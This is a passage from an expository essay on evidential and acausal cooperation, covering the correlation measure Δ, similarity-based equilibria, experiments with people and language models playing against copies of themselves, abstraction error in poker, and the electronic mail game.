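| Help Carol without checking anything | $0.50 |
| Help Carol if Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's | $0.15 |
| Help Carol if Carol's choice is evidence about Alice's | $0.90 |

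Alice would be following a bad policy if she checked whether she is correlated with Bob, because Bob would then check whether he is correlated with Carol. He would refuse to help Alice half the time, even when her choice is evidence about his. If everyone instead checks whether they are correlated with the person they might help, Bob helps Alice exactly when her choice is evidence about his. Finnveden calls this conclusion "quite wild" and remains puzzled by it.

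Finnveden also argues that an evidential agent wouldn't want its successors to act on new correlations of their own. In one example, Alice and Bob each choose a successor, which can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice expects her successor to be correlated with Bob's if she and Bob both choose a certain design. But her choice of design isn't evidence about Bob's side, so she chooses a successor that always defects. The forest-lovers therefore can't justify a concert by pointing out that their descendants will reason like the music-lovers' descendants.

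### Beliefs that nothing can check

All of this assumes that Δ has a correct value. One objection, from online discussions of acausal trade, is that a correlation between two decisions exists only in the beliefs of whoever is reasoning about them. Alice and Bob could know each other's programs completely and still be unable to work out what either will do. If Alice thinks they will probably choose alike, her judgment is based on rules of thumb she learned from other problems.

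Experience tests such judgments only in part. Δ is the difference between what Alice expects if she cooperates and what she expects if she defects. Once she has cooperated, she may learn whether her expectation about cooperating was right, but nothing ever tests her expectation about defecting. Alice and Bob could therefore agree on every mathematical and physical fact and still disagree about Δ.

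Suppose Alice is considering a promise to cooperate with certain kinds of agent. Her rules of thumb suggest that Bob would respond badly, so she doesn't make the promise. Bob's rules suggest that he would have responded by cooperating. They miss the trade, and could miss it every time they meet, because neither sees any evidence that their rules are wrong.

One reply is that people use the same rules of thumb for the choices they make and the ones they don't. Alice doesn't know in advance which of her two expectations experience will test, so she has a reason to form both carefully. Two agents who disagree could also test their rules on other problems with known answers and keep the rules that do best. Another suggestion is to occasionally cooperate at random to see what happens, although this gives up some payoff and could disrupt cooperation that was already working.

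These replies make it more plausible that agents who share a world will converge. They apply less well to the two planets, which can't compare rules or see how a trial turned out. Disagreement could also leave one planet worse off. If the forest-lovers put Δ at 0.5 and the music-lovers put it at 0.2, the forest-lovers hold the concert and get no trees. A careful forest-lover would lower its estimate of Δ to allow for this, but would then need to know what the music-lovers believe about the correlation.

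### Correlation with one's own kind

DiGiovanni (2025) raises a different problem in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If so, a forest-lover who gives up some forestry mostly learns that other forest-lovers are giving it up too.

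Two animals that look and behave almost identically usually share an ancestor. Unrelated species sometimes evolve the same features, but they seldom become that similar. Likewise, two agents whose reasoning matches closely enough to correlate their choices may well share an origin, which would also have shaped their values. Human decisions can depend on mood or on who presents an argument, so even one person's choices on two different days may be only weakly correlated.

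DiGiovanni's claim is about how strongly agents with different values are correlated in practice, so Oesterheld's point that a decision theory is compatible with any values doesn't answer it. Oesterheld conceded that it was hard to draw definite conclusions without an agreed theory of such correlations.

To work out how large the difference has to be before it matters, we can extend the condition from Treutlein's two-type example to any mix of values. Suppose a share p of the agents correlated with A have A's values. Let Δ_own be A's correlation with those agents and Δ_other its correlation with the rest. A loses c for each agent of its own kind that compromises and gains b for each of the others. If there are so many agents that A's own cost is negligible, compromise pays if

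(1 − p) × Δ_other × b > p × Δ_own × c.

Rearranging this gives a minimum for the ratio of the two correlations:

Δ_other / Δ_own > pc / ((1 − p)b).

With b = 3 and c = 1, the minimum depends on p as follows:

| Share p with A's values | Minimum ratio of Δ_other to Δ_own |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1/9 |
| 50% | 1/3 |
| 75% | 1 |
| 90% | 3 |

With p at 50%, compromise is still worthwhile if A is twice as correlated with its own kind as with others, but not if it is four times as correlated. The absolute sizes of the correlations don't matter, so 0.002 and 0.001 are good enough but 0.9 and 0.2 aren't.

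DiGiovanni's objection therefore succeeds at p = 50% if "much more correlated" means at least three times as correlated. The comparison with common descent makes that ratio believable, but an analogy can't establish a figure. If most correlated agents also share A's values, a smaller difference would be enough to rule out the compromise, and at p = 90% no difference is needed.

### Cooperating on a single number

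Players would have less to guess if they were told how similar they are. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study this case in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*. Two people each submit a policy to play for them. Before choosing, each policy receives a single number, possibly noisy, that measures how different the two policies are. A trusted mediator might supply this number.

In the paper's simplest example, each player's policy is a threshold. The player cooperates if the number it sees is no higher than its threshold, and defects otherwise. The number is the distance between the two players' thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, the distance is 1/4, so the player with the lower threshold cooperates a quarter of the time and the other player cooperates half the time.

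If both players choose a threshold of 1, both always cooperate. Their payoffs are those of the donation game plus 1, which doesn't affect the comparison. Suppose A tries to gain by lowering its threshold by a small amount x. The distance between the policies rises to x, so B now cooperates with probability 1 − x. A cooperates with probability 1 − 2x, because its threshold has fallen and the number it sees has risen. In the donation game, A gets

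3(1 − x) − (1 − 2x) = 2 − x,

which is less than the 2 it had. Raising the threshold doesn't help either, since B would defect more often while A went on cooperating every time. B's cooperation falls half as fast as A's, which has the same effect as a Δ of 1/2.

Unlike a class label, this measurement lets B respond when A changes its policy. When A makes its policy less cooperative, the probabilities of the numbers that B sees shift by x, and B's cooperation falls by x, the most the general bound allows.

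Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this example has equilibria besides mutual cooperation. Any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is one, and so is any pair of thresholds at or below 0, where both players always defect. The equilibria also depend on the type of noise. With b = 2 and noise that follows a bell curve, the shared threshold can't be above the curve's peak, so the players cooperate at most half the time.

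A folk theorem like Tennenholtz's also holds. For any outcome that his theorem allows, some measure of difference that takes only the values 0 and 1 makes that outcome an equilibrium. But the measure in the proof is tailored to each outcome, including very unequal ones, and may even give two identical policies a nonzero difference.

More natural measures give fairer results. Suppose the measure is symmetric between the players, is lowest for exact copies, and gives little information when it is high. Then in games like the donation game, an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if no other equilibrium is better for one player and at least as good for the other. Roughly, this is because a player who was getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

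Oesterheld and colleagues then tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. To make the choice harder, they had each network produce a function, and the closer it was to a target function, the more cooperative it counted as. Full cooperation gave each player −1 and full defection −5. The networks took turns adjusting to each other.

In 26 runs, the networks started out random and generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −5.26. In another 28 runs, each network first practised against copies of itself and against random opponents, which taught it to cooperate when the difference was small and defect when it was large. The networks reached a partly cooperative equilibrium in 26 of those runs, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77. They cooperated almost fully after practising, but less once they began adjusting to each other. The researchers also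 warn that practice against random opponents may not prepare a network for a skilled opponent that defects.

As in other program games, even a causal decision theorist can submit a cooperative policy here. The two planets have no mediator, and nothing either planet does now can change a number the other receives.

The similarity score in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) is closer to Δ. It is the probability, from one player's point of view, that the other will make the same change of strategy. A score of 0 gives ordinary Nash equilibrium, and a score of 1 means the players are exact copies. In the donation game, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if the score is at least 1/3, and mutual defection is one if the score is at most 1/3, so players with a score above 1/3 won't get stuck in mutual defection.

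They also prove that two very similar players can't do much worse than the best they could achieve by acting alike. With a score of 0.95, the shortfall in the donation game is at most 0.2. The guarantee weakens quickly in larger groups. With 20 players who all have a score of 0.95 with one another, it allows a shortfall of 62% of the range of payoffs.

A score like this is useful only if it measures correlation. Kundu and colleagues imagine agents who know only that they gave the same answers 95% of the time in extensive tests. But two agents would also agree about 95% of the time if each independently gave the usual answer 97.5% of the time, and their Δ would then be zero.

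### What would settle the question

Watching two agents play repeatedly wouldn't be enough to estimate Δ, which concerns what A should expect while it is still unsure what it will do. Oesterheld points out that if two similar agents always make the same decision, the record of their choices contains no correlation, because neither choice varies.

A better experiment would use many pairs of agents, with a different way of reasoning in each pair. Each agent would play once, without any forecast of its partner. Among pairs whose members have the same information about themselves, the experimenters would compare how often B cooperates when A does and when A doesn't, separately for pairs that share values and pairs that don't. The two results would estimate Δ_own and Δ_other, and so indicate whether their ratio is high enough for a compromise. Software agents suit this best, because experimenters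 can vary their reasoning and values independently.

Nobody can do this with distant civilisations. The forest-lovers would need a theory of what to expect from choices they don't make, so that they and the music-lovers could arrive at the same Δ without communicating. They would also need evidence about how often civilisations that reason alike have different values. Studying many independently evolved species or cultures might provide some, if their ways of reasoning vary separately from their values.

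## What people and language models do when told only what kind of partner they face

Several researchers have told people or language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) little more than what kind of partner they face, then recorded what they chose. It is easy to confuse whether players of the same kind choose alike with whether a player treats its own choice as evidence about its partner's. Players who all defect out of habit choose alike without treating their choices as evidence of anything, and a player who is sure that its partner will mirror it may be wrong.

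### Twenty friends

In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) describes testing superrationality on twenty friends for his 1983 column. Each friend sent him a single choice, C (cooperate) or D (defect), which served as their move in a prisoner's dilemma against each of the other 19. Two cooperators got $3 each, and two defectors got $1 each. If a defector met a cooperator, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would have earned $57 if everyone had cooperated and $19 if everyone had defected.

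Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated, so each defector got $43 and each cooperator $15. Hofstadter had expected most of them to cooperate.

The class still predicted the total well. The first seven replies Hofstadter reports were five defections and two cooperations, which scales up to about 14 and 6 among all twenty. But one group playing once gives only one rate of cooperation, and that rate would be the same whether all twenty had decided independently or the six cooperators had followed a single argument that could as easily have led them all to defect. Δ would be zero in the first case and well above zero in the second.

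The friends' reasons are better evidence on the second question. One defector lost sleep over the decision but concluded that his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's. One cooperator flipped a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to record him as a defector. Hofstadter complained that people were cooperating for the wrong reasons.

Scott Buresh came closest to the argument. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and predicted six or seven cooperators, which was almost exactly right. He then took that number as fixed and defected. He used his own mind as evidence about the others, but he didn't treat his final decision as further evidence.

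An evidential theorist would also have needed a fairly strong correlation to cooperate. If 30% of the independent deciders cooperate, cooperating pays only when more than about 39% of the others decide exactly as the player does. (Unlike in the donation game, the independent deciders matter, because defecting gains $2 against a cooperator but only $1 against a defector.)

Some people would defect however similar their partner was to them. The logician Raymond Smullyan insisted to Hofstadter that he would defect even against his twin or his clone.

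### Projecting one's own choice onto others

Psychologists call the tendency to expect others to act as you do "social projection". *Evidential Reasoning in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Acevedo and Krueger, 2005) applied this idea to cooperation, and *Methodological individualism in experimental games* (Krueger, 2008) explains the theory. In this theory, players start out unsure what others will do, but realise that they will probably choose as most people do. They therefore expect more cooperation if they cooperate themselves, and choose as an evidential theorist would, without having to think that they influence anyone.

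Suppose a player considers every rate of cooperation from 0% to 100% equally likely and treats their own choice as a random draw from the population. The probability that a partner cooperates is then 2/3 if the player cooperates and 1/3 if the player defects. Δ is therefore 1/3, which leaves the player indifferent in the donation game. Someone who had first heard the seven replies above would get 0.4 and 0.3, so Δ would fall to 0.1. This kind of projection is strongest in people who know least about the population.

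People seem to project their own behavior onto others selectively. According to Krueger, most people strongly expect members of their own groups to act as they do, but expect this much less strongly of outsiders. Acevedo and Krueger's evidence suggests that players reason this way about human partners but not non-human ones. Krueger and Acevedo (2007), in *Perceptions of Self and Other in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that players who project their own attitudes onto others are more likely to cooperate, independently of concern for their reputation or self-image.

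That finding is consistent with evidential reasoning but doesn't establish it. Someone who has already decided to cooperate, for whatever reason, may then assume that others will too. Some people may also mistakenly believe that their choice influences their partner's. A rival theory, "team reasoning", holds that players ask "what should we do?" and then do their part. Krueger objects that the experiments offered for team reasoning don't support it over evidential reasoning, because both theories predict the same choices. For the same reason, a high rate of cooperation can't show that people are reasoning evidentially.

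### Similarity as a threshold

Ilan Fischer proposed a more exact rule in 2009. As Encyclopedia.pub summarises it, people cooperate when their perceived similarity to their partner exceeds a threshold set by the game's payoffs. *The Role of Perceived Similarity in Social Dilemmas*, a University of Delaware thesis that tests this hypothesis, defines similarity as the probability that the partner will make the same choice.

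In the donation game, this probability has to exceed 2/3 if it is the same for both options. Lewis derived the same threshold from Newcomb's problem.

*The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation* tested the idea in three games that people played once, including the prisoner's dilemma. People formed an impression of how similar a stranger was to them after only a short encounter, and this impression and the payoffs together accounted for their choices. The impression could still be wrong, because people may match by chance or one may imitate the other to look similar.

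The definition of similarity can also lead to a mistake. A player who intends to cooperate and thinks 95% of people do will put the chance of a match at 95%, far above the threshold, even if they think the two choices are independent. An experimenter has to ask how likely a match is under each option to find out whether the player sees any correlation.

Liking can also produce the same behaviour. Suppose A thinks B's choice is independent of its own, but cares about B's payoff w times as much as its own. Cooperating lowers A's payoff by 1 and raises B's by 3, so A should cooperate when 3w is more than 1. Caring about B a third as much as oneself therefore has the same effect as a Δ of 1/3. In this game, concern for others can lead to cooperation even when it is weaker than self-interest. Krueger thinks it would have to be stronger, and that such preferences are therefore unlikely to explain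 cooperation.

Similarity does affect how much people care. *Similarity predicts cross-national social preferences* describes it as a cue for how favourably people want to treat other nations, partly because it can signal kinship. People may also help similar partners because they expect help in return. FernUniversität in Hagen's *Intergroup similarity, reciprocity expectations and inter-group helping* reports an online experiment that varied similarity and expected reciprocity separately. Each one's effect on people's willingness to help depended on the other, so an experiment that varies only similarity can't separate their effects.

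### Giving up a sure dollar

Newcomb's problem avoids both difficulties, because there is no partner to like or repay. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran a version with real money in four online studies with 1,305 participants in all. One box always held $1. A second box held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The researchers did not tell participants how accurate the system was.

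In the first study, 41% of participants gave up the guaranteed dollar, compared with 26% when a random wheel determined the contents of the second box. In the second study, 42% to 45% gave it up with the AI and 15.3% with a random process. A third study replaced the boxes with everyday stories, such as a job interview. In that study, 26.7% made the equivalent choice with an AI predictor, 36.6% with a human expert and 10.6% with no predictor.

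The AI made no real predictions, so participants' choices had no correlation with the contents of the box. Many participants still acted as if their choice indicated what was in the box. This is fairly good evidence that a description of the other party alone can change how people reason. It also shows that people can reason this way when there is no correlation.

It is less clear that these participants were calculating expected values. As in the donation game, a player gives up 1 for a possible 3, so an evidential theorist should leave the dollar only if the predictor is more than two-thirds accurate. In the second study, participants put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, which makes taking only the second box worth $1.86 and taking both worth $2.14. Those who left the dollar and those who took it also gave the AI similar accuracy ratings.

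Naito and Shirado conclude that believing the AI is accurate isn't enough to make people give up the dollar, and that they also have to connect their actual choice with the one they expected to make. Some people must have had another reason, because between 15% and 26% gave up the dollar even when nothing had predicted their choice.

In the fourth study, participants played five rounds and saw the results. Even when the AI had always predicted that they would take both boxes, 30.6% left the dollar in the final round. Across both versions of this study, the AI's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because participants adapted to its fixed predictions. Predictions can therefore match choices more often in repeated play even if the forecasting has not improved.

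### Language models and the names of their opponents

With language models, experimenters can change the description of the opponent and keep everything else the same. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, did this with the game of guessing two-thirds of the average. He gave 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google three versions of the prompt, 50 times each. The versions described the opponents as humans, other AI models or "AI models like you".

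Of the 28 models, 21 guessed clearly lower against AIs than against humans. Their guesses averaged 19.0 against humans (median 20), 5.4 against other AIs (median 0) and 3.7 against models like themselves (median 0). The other seven, mostly older or smaller, either didn't distinguish between opponents or did so inconsistently. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a median guess of 50 against all three kinds of opponent.

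Kim interprets the pattern as a sign that the models are self-aware and rank themselves as the most rational players. But recall could explain much of the pattern. Game theory textbooks give both the answer for perfectly rational players and the guesses that people typically make. A language model could combine those facts with the common idea that machines are more logical than people, without having any representation of itself.

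The game also can't show whether a model treats its own choice as evidence of what its opponents will choose. If the opponents are exact copies that always make the same guess, every number ties, so a model certain of this would have no reason to prefer 0. Some of the guesses also don't fit any consistent prediction of what copies would guess. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 7.7 against models like itself, but if its opponents had guessed the same, the target would have been about 5.2.

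Kim acknowledges that models already guessing 0 can't go lower, and that the wording of the prompts may affect the results. His paper gives that wording as "other AI models" in one place and "advanced AI models" in another, and the second wording could by itself lead to a lower guess.

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, used a game in which players do better if they all cooperate. In each of 20 rounds, every player got 10 points and decided how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. With two players, each point contributed returns 0.8 points to each player, so the giver loses 0.2 and the partner gains 0.8. In a single round, an evidential theorist would contribute if Δ were above 1/4.

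In the first two studies, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The prompt told each model either that it faced "another AI agent" or, falsely, that its opponent was the same model. Some prompts also told the models to put the common good first, and others to maximise their own points.

In the first study, the same-model label changed average contributions by up to about 4 points. When both players had selfish instructions, GPT-4o contributed 2.98 points more under that label. When both had instructions to serve the common good, it contributed 2.25 points less. The second study reworded the rules, stopped reminding the models who their opponent was, and no longer asked for their reasoning. The differences shrank to 0.15 points more with selfish instructions and 0.47 points less with common-good instructions. If the label had simply made the models expect matching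 choices, it should have raised contributions in all four cases.

In the third study, four real copies of each model played together under either label. Sonnet 4 with instructions to serve the common good contributed up to nearly 2.5 points more when told it was playing itself, but with selfish instructions the label made no significant difference. Llama 4 with selfish instructions contributed less when told it was playing itself. Since the players were copies under both labels, these differences came from what the models were told about their opponents.

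They still don't measure believed Δ. With four players, each point costs the giver 0.6 and gives the other three 1.2 between them, so the threshold rises to 1/2. Over 20 rounds, a model can also contribute early only because it predicts that the others will contribute in return.

### Training a model against its copies

In August 2026, researchers reported that training changed the views a model expresses about such games. They trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat responses that score well. The prompts described prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of the model. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1.

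The researchers collected 16 responses to each prompt and scored each one by its average result against the other 15. They then reinforced each response according to how far its score was above or below the group's average. Suppose eight responses cooperate and eight defect. Each cooperator meets seven cooperators and eight defectors and averages −0.07, while each defector meets eight cooperators and seven defectors and averages 1.07. Training therefore favours defection, even though the group would average 1 if all cooperated and 0 if all defected. The method evaluates each response while holding the behaviour of the others fixed, as a causal decision theorist would.

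Training also changed Kimi's answers outside the game. Kimi became 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct. Of its answers to 130 questions about decision theory, 24 changed from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and two changed the other way. By comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 samples.

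These stated views depended heavily on wording. Before training, Kimi never agreed that cooperating with a twin is irrational, and afterwards it agreed 18 times out of 20. But when asked whether the LessWrong site recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it said no 20 times out of 20 both before and after training.

Models also rely partly on recall. In one response from the start of training, Kimi recognised the prisoner's dilemma, named Hofstadter and superrationality, and observed that such puzzles are often designed to elicit cooperation. It may have been working out what the questioner wanted as much as what its copy would do.

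The researchers chose a very simple setting to make the effect easy to observe, and they don't expect companies to train models in exactly this way. But their result shows that a model's tendency to treat its choice as evidence isn't a fixed property of its class. Two models with the same origin could differ in this tendency because only one had received such training.

### What a clean measurement of Δ would require

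Copies of a language model don't automatically have a high Δ. These models usually pick their words partly at random, so two copies given the same prompt have the same probability of cooperating but may choose differently. If some prompts make cooperation more likely than others, the copies' choices are correlated across prompts but independent on any single prompt, as with the two planets that share a temperament. Experimenters therefore need to test many different prompts and find out whether the model can tell in advance which kind it has, because if it can, its own choice doesn't help it predict its copy's.

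They also need many pairs. If half the players cooperate and the true Δ is 0.4, it takes about 750 independent pairs to put the estimate two standard errors above the threshold of 1/3. Running that many pairs is cheap with language models but expensive with people.

To measure believed Δ, experimenters should ask players, before they choose, for the probability that their partner will cooperate if they cooperate and the probability if they don't. Some players should choose without being asked, in case the questions suggest the evidential argument.

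A control group can help separate cooperation based on evidence from cooperation based on liking. Its members would face the same kind of partner, who would still receive the money, but a coin would pick the partner's move. The coin should be weighted to pick cooperation as often as such partners normally do. Δ is then zero by design, so any remaining cooperation must come from liking, habit or error. Playing once and anonymously would rule out later repayment, though some players might still want to return a kindness they expect from a real partner but not from a coin.

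Experiments with language models should also vary what a model is told about its partner independently of who the partner is, so that sometimes it plays a copy of itself without knowing it, and sometimes it plays a different model that has been given its name. Unfamiliar stories and payoffs would make it harder for the model to recall a textbook answer. Testing several wordings of each prompt, fixed before anyone sees the results, would show how much of the effect comes from the phrasing.

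## How much accuracy a summary loses, and when the loss matters

Any estimate of Δ, whether from an experiment or from a summary of the counterpart, contains some error. How much error a trade can tolerate depends on its payoffs.

Suppose B cooperates exactly when it predicts that A will, and its prediction is right with probability r whatever A does. If A cooperates, B cooperates with probability r. If A defects, B cooperates only by mistake, with probability 1 − r. Therefore

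Δ = r − (1 − r) = 2r − 1.

By Lewis's condition, r must exceed (1 + c/b)/2. With c = 1, the minimum is:

| Benefit b | Accuracy B needs |
|---|---|
| 30 | 52% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 1.5 | 83% |
| 1.1 | 95% |

If switching to a summary of A lowers B's accuracy from 90% to 70%, the trade in the running example continues, but the value of cooperating falls from 1.7 to 1.1. With b = 1.5, the same drop in accuracy would end the trade.

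B also has to be accurate about both of A's options. If B is right with probability r₁ when A cooperates and r₀ when A defects, then Δ = r₁ + r₀ − 1. Suppose nine planets in ten defect, and B uses its summary to correctly identify 99% of the defectors but only 30% of the cooperators. B is right 92% of the time overall, but Δ is only 0.29, which is too low for b = 3.

A may also misjudge Δ. This matters only if the mistake puts A's estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. A then loses the difference between bΔ and c, which is small when the true Δ is close to the threshold. If Δ is really 0.3 and A thinks it is 0.4, A cooperates and loses 0.1 on average. If Δ is really 0.8 and A thinks it is 0.3, A defects and gives up 1.4.

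### Summaries that lose nothing

A can ignore some differences between counterparts without making worse decisions. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extended a standard model of planning under uncertainty by adding descriptions of other agents to the things the planner is unsure about. These descriptions can include an agent's beliefs and preferences, so there may be very many of them. *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (2014) shortens the list by merging behaviourally equivalent descriptions, meaning those that lead to the same behaviour. The planner's decisions remain as good as before.

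*Minimal Mental Models* (Pynadath and Marsella, 2007) measured how much merging is possible in a simulated classroom. A bully decides whether to pick on a victim while another student looks on, and the bully has to predict whom the teacher will punish. He describes the teacher by three weights, one for how much she cares about each student. If the weights add up to 1 and change in steps of 0.1, there are 66 possible teachers.

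The teacher has 2,401 possible punishment policies, but most make no sense for her. For example, she would never punish the bully only when he leaves the victim alone. The 66 teachers followed only four or five different policies, depending on what the bully wanted. He could also treat teachers as the same if their policies differed in ways that didn't matter to him, which left two to four groups. For instance, if the onlooker will laugh at the victim anyway, the bully doesn't care whether the teacher punishes the onlooker.

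Merging beyond this point reduced the payoff of some kinds of bully much more than others. Of the 66 kinds that Pynadath and Marsella tried, seven could treat all teachers alike and lose no more than 10% of their expected payoff. Another kind needed four models and could lose up to half of its payoff if even one was dropped.

The bully has to work out what each of the 66 teachers would do before he knows which ones to merge, so merging reduces his work only later, when he has fewer possibilities to track. The regress doesn't arise here because the bully assumes the teacher already knows what kind of bully he is.

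An evidential theorist in the donation game could merge even more. A should cooperate with a counterpart whose Δ is 0.5 and with one whose Δ is 0.9, so A only needs to know whether Δ is above the threshold. *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* also considers merging all descriptions that lead to the same action at a given moment. In the donation game, this could lose information A needs, because A has to compare what B does under both of A's options. It could merge a B that always cooperates with a B that cooperates only if it predicts that A will. If A is about to cooperate, the forecast "B cooperates" may be right for both, but Δ is zero for the first and may be close to 1 for the second.

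### Simplified games and their error bounds

Merging only situations whose differences don't matter rarely shrinks a large game enough. Limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has about 10¹⁸ states even with two players. Poker researchers therefore build a smaller game that treats similar hands as the same, calculate an equilibrium of that game, and use its strategy in the real one. Libratus, a program that beat four top professionals at a version without fixed bet sizes, relied partly on this method. The smaller game usually simplifies the opponent too, because the opponent can't tell the merged hands apart either.

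Kroer and Sandholm (2014), in *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games*, proved a limit on how much a player can lose by merging situations. The error from merging two situations can come from differences in their payoffs, in the odds of later chance events, and in the odds of what the opponent is holding. The bound weights these errors by how likely they are to matter and adds them up over the decisions a player makes in one game.

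Weighting differences by probability greatly changes which hands count as similar. A pair of aces gets a different result from a pair of kings against at least one opposing hand, and the same is true of aces and twos. A worst-case measure therefore rates aces as different from kings as from twos, while a probability-weighted measure rates aces as much closer to kings than to twos.

Kroer and Sandholm calculated the bound for a poker game in which each player rolls a private die in each of two rounds, and the higher total wins. They merged the 36 situations a player could face after the second roll into fewer groups. With one or two groups, the bound was larger than the biggest payoff in the game, so it guaranteed nothing. With eight groups, it was smaller than the loss from always folding. With eleven, it was zero, presumably because only the total counts and two dice have eleven possible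 totals.

In a second experiment, the players' dice were correlated, so merging rolls also distorted the odds of what the opponent had rolled. With the strongest correlation, the two players together could have gained about 0.25 by switching to better strategies, whereas a player who always folds could gain 1.

Finding an exact equilibrium of the smaller game often takes too much computation. In *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds*, Kroer and Sandholm (2018) proved the first bounds for a player who finds only an approximate one. Like the earlier bounds, theirs apply to any number of players and to games in which everyone can gain. They still require merged situations to match in the decisions that lead to each outcome, a requirement that the best practical methods for simplifying poker don't meet. Kroer and Sandholm give a counterexample in which dropping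 this requirement allows a large error that bounds of this kind can't measure.

These bounds limit how much a player could gain by changing its own strategy while everyone else's stays the same. That gain is zero under mutual defection in the donation game, so a bound of zero does not guarantee that a summary preserves the correlation needed for trade.

### When a finer model plays worse

A more detailed model does not always give a better strategy. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) shows this even in a poker game with six cards: two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player gets a private card and bets, then both see a shared card and bet again. A player whose card matches the shared card wins, and otherwise the higher card wins.

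Waugh and colleagues simplified this game in several ways and measured how exploitable each resulting strategy was in the real game. Exploitability is how much an opponent who knows the strategy can gain from its flaws, measured here in thousandths of a small bet per hand.

| What the player can tell about the private card | Opponent modelled in full | Opponent simplified in the same way |
|---|---|---|
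| Nothing | 219.3 | 755.8 |
| Whether it is a jack | 126.3 | 440.6 |
| Whether it is a king | 69.0 | 272.2 |
| Its exact rank | 55.2 | 359.9 |

In every row, the simplified player knows only whether the shared card makes a pair. When both players went from recognising kings to recognising all three ranks, exploitability rose from 272.2 to 359.9. The smaller games can have several equilibria, but even the least exploitable one with all three ranks had an exploitability of 357.7. Exploitability also rose, from 238.0 to 373.3, when both players gained a second bet size instead of being able to bet only all their chips.

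A small zero-sum game shows the cause. The table gives A's payoffs, and B loses whatever A gains.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Bottom | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose A's model allows A only "bottom" and B only column 3. A plays bottom, which never earns less than 5 in the real game. A then refines the model by adding "top" to its own options. Top earns 8 against column 3, so A switches to it, exploiting a weakness that only the modeled B has. The real B chooses column 4, and A earns 0.

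Giving the imaginary B more options can also make A do worse in the real game. If this B has only columns 1 and 2, A can guarantee 7 in the model by playing bottom at least 5/8 of the time. This range includes A's best strategy for the real game, which is to play bottom 8/9 of the time. With column 3 added, A's only best strategy in the model is to play bottom 6/11 of the time. That strategy guarantees only 3.3 in the real game, while every strategy in the earlier range guarantees at least 3.75.

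Waugh and colleagues prove that a finer model of oneself can't do harm in a zero-sum game if the model of the opponent is complete, as in the middle column of the poker table. But players simplify because a complete model of the opponent needs more computing resources than they have.

Waugh and colleagues acknowledge that, roughly speaking, the program built on the largest simplified game had won the annual computer poker competition each year. Finer models may therefore usually help against ordinary opponents. High exploitability matters when an opponent finds the flaw, as the programs trained to beat KataGo at Go did.

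### Cutting a chain of beliefs short

A type can represent a belief hierarchy with infinitely many orders, but an agent that has to write down its beliefs would stop after a few. Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that the orders it leaves out can determine what it should do. The version below simplifies his payoffs slightly.

Ann and Bob each decide whether to climb a mountain to hunt deer or stay at home. Staying at home is worth 0. If the deer are on the mountain and both hunters climb, each gets 1. A hunter loses 2 by climbing alone or by climbing when there are no deer. The deer are there half the time, and only Ann can see whether they are.

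If they are, Ann's computer sends a message to Bob's. Bob's computer automatically confirms it, Ann's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 10% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each hunter then sees how many messages their own computer sent.

1. **Ann's computer sent none.** She knows there are no deer, so she stays at home.
2. **Bob's computer sent none.** Either there are no deer, which has a probability of 0.5, or Ann's first message got lost, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Bob therefore puts the chance of deer at 0.05/0.55, or about 9%, and stays at home.
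3. **Ann's computer sent one.** Either her message got lost (0.1), or it arrived and Bob's confirmation got lost (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The chance that hers got lost is 0.1/0.19, or about 53%, and in that case Bob stays at home. Climbing is worth at most 0.474 − 2 × 0.526, or about −0.58, so Ann stays at home.
4. **Bob's computer sent one.** There is a 53% chance that his message got lost. Ann's computer has then sent only one, so she stays at home, and Bob does too.

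The same calculation applies after every further message, so the hunters never climb. A more reliable network wouldn't help, because a hunter's last message is always slightly more likely to have been lost than the reply to it.

If it were common knowledge that the deer are there, climbing together would be an equilibrium. After a hundred messages, Ann knows that the deer are there, knows that Bob knows, knows that Bob knows that she knows, and so on for many orders. A summary that kept only the first five orders would be the same after a hundred messages as under common knowledge. Anyone using it would predict that the hunters might climb, which is wrong for the hunters with the computers.

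The hunters can do better with less communication. Suppose Ann's computer sends one message and Bob's computer never confirms it. If Bob climbs whenever the message arrives, Ann's expected payoff from climbing when the deer are there is 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.7. Bob gets 1 whenever he receives the message and climbs.

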